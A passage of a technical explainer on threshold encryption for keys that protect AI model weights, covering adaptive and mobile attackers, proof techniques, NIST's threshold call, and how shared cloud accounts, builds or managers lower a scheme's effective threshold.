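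The hybrid requires each holder to keep two secrets and send two replies. If three holders lose either secret, nobody can open the checkpoint. The extra work is probably worthwhile for weights that must stay secret for a decade, because a thief who copies the files today would have to break both ElGamal and ML-KEM. A company that distrusts structured lattices could also encrypt the shares with FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices and adds about 22 KB per share.

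## Judging security when attackers choose which holders to corrupt

All the threshold schemes described so far are designed to preserve secrecy against an attacker who controls at most k − 1 holders, but whether they do can depend on when the attacker chooses those holders.

*Adaptive Security for Threshold Cryptosystems* (Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes static attackers from adaptive ones. A static attacker chooses which holders to corrupt before the protocol starts. An adaptive attacker can choose at any time while the protocol runs, and can base each choice on everything seen so far, including the secrets of holders already corrupted. The limit on how many holders can be corrupted is the same for both.

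A mobile attacker moves from holder to holder between runs and can collect three shares while controlling only one holder at a time. Refreshing the shares between thefts prevents this, as long as the honest holders delete their old ones.

### A random committee from a large pool

Suppose a company draws five of its 100 engineers at random, gives them a 3-of-5 split of the wrapping key and announces their names. An attacker can bribe up to three engineers. A static attacker has to choose them before the draw. There are 161,700 possible groups of three, and only ten consist entirely of share holders, so the chance of success is 1 in 16,170. An adaptive attacker waits for the announcement, bribes three of the five and always succeeds.

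The gap between choosing targets before and after the holders are drawn grows with the number of servers and holders. If 30 of 1,000 servers are drawn at random to hold shares of a 16-of-30 key, an attacker who picks 100 servers in advance has about a 1 in 700 million chance of getting the key, while one who picks after the draw needs to corrupt only 16. Brandão and Peralta call this kind of design a classical example of a protocol that adaptive corruption breaks.

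Keeping the holders' names secret helps only until they act, and it may not help even before then. Bormet, Othman and Wagner (2026), in *Threshold Encryption with Internally Motivated Corruptions*, observe that neither model covers a party who decides to become corrupt because of secret information. For example, an attacker could advertise a reward for key shares and let the anonymous holders come forward.

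### Bribing one holder at a time

An intelligence service that bribes key holders is an adaptive attacker, because it can choose each target based on what earlier bribes revealed. It might bribe holder 1, learn from that person's email that holder 2 is in debt, and approach holder 2 next.

An attacker who corrupts three of the five holders can recover the key, whatever security proof the scheme has. An adaptive security proof guarantees that corrupting two carefully chosen holders helps the attacker no more than corrupting two at random.

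### What a static proof does

A security proof for threshold ElGamal shows that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. The proof uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives an instance of the hard problem and imitates the honest holders when interacting with the attacker. The simulator gets a public key, say 25, but not the private key, 42.

A static attacker chooses which holders to corrupt at the start, say 1 and 2. The simulator makes up shares for them, say 11 and 20. The other shares depend on 42, which the simulator doesn't know, but it can still compute their public values. Holder 3's share would be 42 − 3 × 11 + 3 × 20, so its public value is 25 × 16²⁷, which is 96 modulo 389. The attacker sees nothing unusual and never asks for holder 3's share.

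An adaptive attacker can look at the 96 and then corrupt holder 3. The simulator would have to hand over the exponent that turns 16 into 96. That exponent is 69, but finding it means solving a discrete logarithm, so the proof can't continue. Das, Ren and Yang, in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, conclude that standard threshold ElGamal can't be proved adaptively secure.

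This is a gap in the proof and doesn't give anyone a way to attack the scheme. The real holder 3 has the 69 in memory, and two real shares still reveal nothing about the key.

### Guessing the corrupted holders

The simulator can also guess which holders the attacker will corrupt. With five holders and at most two corrupted, it picks one of the ten pairs at random, makes up shares for that pair and aborts if the attacker corrupts anyone else. The guess is right at least one time in ten, so an adaptive attacker's chance of success is at most ten times the bound from the static proof.

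The cost rises quickly with the size of the group. The last column assumes that the static proof gives 128 bits of security.

| Holders | Corrupted | Possible groups | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 125 |
| 20 | 9 | 167,960 | 111 |
| 100 | 33 | about 2⁸⁸ | 40 |

With five holders, guessing which group the attacker will corrupt loses about three bits of security, close to the shortfall that Brandão and Peralta tolerate in a nominally 128-bit scheme. Canetti and colleagues dismiss guessing because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of holders. But even 111 bits is far beyond what anyone can compute, so a company with up to about 20 fixed holders can accept a static proof. A group of 100 would need an adaptive proof or a stronger curve such as P-521, whose security would fall from about 256 bits to 168.

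The count has to include everyone who could become a holder. In the example with 100 engineers, the attacker chooses among 161,700 groups. Multiplying that by the static attacker's 1 in 16,170 chance of success gives a limit of 10 on the adaptive attacker's chance. A probability limit above 1 guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the adaptive attack always working.

Mobile attackers also increase the security loss. If the attacker can control a different pair of holders each month, the simulator has to guess 12 pairs for one year. With 10 possible pairs each month, there are 10¹² combinations, so the proof loses about 40 bits of security.

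### Erasing old state and faking only one holder

Canetti and colleagues published efficient adaptively secure protocols for key generation and for DSA and RSA signatures. One of their tools is erasure. If a holder deletes a temporary secret before publishing anything that depends on it, an attacker who corrupts the holder later won't find it, and the simulator doesn't have to produce it. In threshold ElGamal, holder 3 could erase the random number used in its proof of correct decryption before sending the reply, but it must keep its share for the next decryption.

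Erasure is also hard to carry out, because the holder has to overwrite every backup and virtual-machine snapshot too.

Recorded messages between holders, like shares sent to a combiner, are also a risk because they may contain values that the recipient has since erased. To keep them unreadable, both sides can derive a new symmetric key after every message and delete the old one, without any extra communication.

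For secrets that holders must keep, Canetti and colleagues use a technique they call the single-inconsistent-player technique. The simplest example uses additive shares. Suppose the key behind the public value 25 is the sum of five numbers, one per holder. The simulator picks four of them itself, say 11, 80, 29 and 63. For the fifth, it can compute the public value, 42, but not the number, 53. It therefore lacks only one holder's number, whereas in the polynomial example it lacked those of all three honest holders.

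The simulator picks the problem holder at random, and the attacker can't tell which holder it is. If the attacker corrupts that holder, the simulator rewinds the attacker and tries again with new random choices. With two of five holders corrupted, the chance of a bad choice is 2 in 5, so the simulator rewinds less than once on average. With 33 of 100 corrupted, the chance of a bad choice is about a third. Guessing the whole corrupted group would succeed only once in 2⁸⁸ tries.

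Rewinding happens only in the proof, but it restricts the protocol. Canetti and colleagues warn that it may cause difficulties when runs overlap, a case they leave out. According to Libert and Yung's *Adaptively Secure Non-Interactive Threshold Cryptosystems*, using Canetti and colleagues' approach with RSA signatures also required every server to refresh its share after each operation. This effectively turned a k-of-n scheme into n-of-n, until later work removed the limitation.

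### Giving the simulator every share

The simulator can handle adaptive corruption if it knows all the shares, which is possible when many private keys fit one public key. With the generators 16 and 13, for example, the public key 25 equals both 16⁴² × 13⁰ and 16³⁴ × 13¹. A simulator can choose such a pair of exponents itself and place the hard problem elsewhere.

Libert and Yung used related ideas to build the first threshold encryption scheme that combined adaptive security, resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks, short shares and a single reply from each holder. The scheme uses a group whose order is a product of three secret primes. If the primes leak, security is proven only against static attackers, who choose which holders to corrupt in advance.

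Libert and Yung's later scheme, in *Non-Interactive CCA-Secure Threshold Cryptosystems with Adaptive Security*, can use groups of prime order, which makes it much easier to combine with distributed key generation. In one version, a ciphertext consists of 21 group elements, which adds 1,280 bytes to the message. Encryption takes 19 exponentiations, and checking a ciphertext takes a product of 12 elliptic-curve pairings. Another version needs only six pairings. The added size and computation are small for a 32-byte data key, but the software that wraps the key has to support pairings.

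Das and colleagues found a cheaper method that leaves encryption unchanged. Each holder gets a second share, from a polynomial that is 0 at x = 0. If that polynomial is 6x + 5x², holders 1, 3 and 5 get the extra shares 11, 63 and 58. To decrypt the earlier ciphertext value, 216, the holders proceed as follows:

1. Each holder hashes the ciphertext to a group element, say 35.
2. Holder 1 computes 216⁶⁴ × 35¹¹ = 175. Holders 3 and 5 get 330 and 49 in the same way.
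3. The combiner applies the usual Lagrange weights, 14, 23 and 61, and gets 164, the same shared value as before.

The extra factors cancel because the second shares combine to 0. In the proof, the simulator instead uses a polynomial that isn't 0 at x = 0. An attacker with two shares can't tell the difference, and the simulator can reveal any holder's shares on demand.

Resisting chosen-ciphertext attacks takes a third share per holder. Das and colleagues compared this version with Shoup and Gennaro's scheme, using Python code on a laptop-class processor and a threshold setting of 64:

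| | Shoup and Gennaro | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| One partial decryption | 1.9 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Combining the replies | 107 ms | 182 ms |
| One reply with its proof | 224 bytes | 288 bytes |

Since encryption stays the same, a company that already uses TDH2 should be able to keep its public key and its wrapped data keys, and would only need to hand out the extra shares. As in Pedersen's scheme, nobody must know the discrete logarithm between the generators, because a holder who knew it could pass off a false reply. Shoup's modification of TDH2 achieves the same goal with an argument from an encryption scheme that he and Ronald Cramer published in 1998.

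A quantum computer would break all of these schemes. Das and colleagues mention one adaptively secure scheme based on lattices. In *Silent Threshold Encryption with One-Shot Adaptive Security*, Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner (2025) describe another scheme that is plausibly quantum-resistant and prove it secure against a particular form of adaptive corruption.

### A possible attack on threshold signatures

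Some threshold Schnorr signature schemes may be vulnerable to adaptive attackers, as well as hard to prove secure. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes an attack that works if a certain search problem is easy. It applies to schemes in which the holders' shares lie on a polynomial and everyone can see the generator raised to each share, including all variants of the widely used FROST protocol. Nobody can therefore prove these schemes secure against an adaptive attacker who corrupts k − 1 holders without modifying them or assuming that the search problem is hard. The paper extends this result to attackers who corrupt somewhat fewer holders.

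*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves forms of adaptive security for FROST. Given the other result, a proof that covers all k − 1 corruptions must rely on an assumption of this kind.

The attack concerns forging signatures. Threshold ElGamal publishes values of the same form, so its adaptive proof fails too, but Crites and Stewart's result doesn't provide a way to decrypt anything. The attack could still matter indirectly if a company uses threshold Schnorr signatures to approve releases or sign wrapped data keys. Even then, the guessing argument limits the security loss to a factor of ten for five holders.

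In slides for NIST's January workshop, Crites (2026) lists ways around the result. One is to add terms to the holders' public values, much as Das and colleagues do, but identifying a cheater then typically takes additional proofs. Another is to keep those values secret, which requires masking because partial signatures can leak them.

### What NIST's threshold call demands

Brandão and Peralta set a different standard for each type of attacker:

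| Attacker | What a submission must contain |
|---|---|
| Active, meaning corrupted holders may break the rules | a proof, which may assume static corruption |
| Adaptive | a technical argument, with a strong preference for a proof |
| Mobile | a discussion of how corrupted holders could recover or be replaced |

The technical argument is meant mainly to exclude protocols that are proven secure against static corruption but would leak the key under adaptive corruption. The last requirement, to discuss recovery, became stricter during drafting. In April 2025, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025) still described this discussion as a recommendation. Submissions still don't have to include a recovery protocol.

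The required 128 bits of security can apply to the static case only, but NIST encourages teams to say which parameters would give 128 bits against adaptive attackers. A company with many holders should look for those parameters.

Anyone judging a scheme should also check which properties its proof covers. Key secrecy always counts as critical, but a submitting team can treat availability as less important and let corrupted holders stop a decryption. For a weight key, this could leave the owner unable to load the model. Submissions must also explain what breaks when an attacker exceeds the threshold.

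### When several holders fall together

All these proofs count holders, but an attacker may be able to corrupt several at once. Suppose a company has set up its 3-of-5 split like this:

| Holder | Share kept in | Software | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloud account A | build X | head of security |
| 2 | cloud account A | build X | head of research |
| 3 | cloud account A | build Y | head of research |
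| 4 | cloud account B | build X | head of legal |
| 5 | smartcard | card maker's | head of legal |

The nominal threshold is three, but an attacker who takes over cloud account A gets the shares of holders 1, 2 and 3, which are enough to recover the key. An attacker who inserts malicious code into build X can also recover it, using the shares of holders 1, 2 and 4. The effective threshold, the smallest number of separate compromises that yields the key, is therefore one.

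Moving holder 2's share to a third cloud account closes the first route but not the second. If holder 2 also switches to build Y, no single account, build or manager exposes three shares. The effective threshold is then two, because compromising account A still exposes the shares of holders 1 and 3, and the head of legal could pressure holders 4 and 5 into cooperating. An effective threshold of three would require that no two holders have an account, build or manager in common.

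Shared dependencies can matter more than the threshold. Suppose each of five holders independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted in a year. The chance that at least three are corrupted is about 0.12%. If a shared account exposes three shares and has a 1% chance of being taken over, it adds more than eight times as much risk.

They also make it easier to lose the key. If the provider deletes account A, three shares disappear, and the remaining two aren't enough to recover the key. No release can happen during an outage there.

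An adaptive attacker can discover these weaknesses while corrupting holders. By bribing holder 1, the attacker may learn that three shares are in one account, and then target that account's administrator. An adaptive proof doesn't cover this attack, because taking over the account counts as three corruptions, one more than the limit.

An auditor can measure the effective threshold by applying the earlier test for minimal groups to causes of failure instead of people:

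1. For each holder, list everything that could expose the share, such as the cloud account, the backups, the software and its update server, the device model, and anyone who can give the holder orders. Include governments that could compel the holder or the provider.
2. Under each cause, list all the shares it would expose.
3. Find the smallest number of causes that together expose k shares.
4. Repeat the search for loss, looking for the fewest causes that could destroy more than n − k shares.

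If step 3 gives one, the company should separate the holders before it spends money on a scheme with an adaptive proof.
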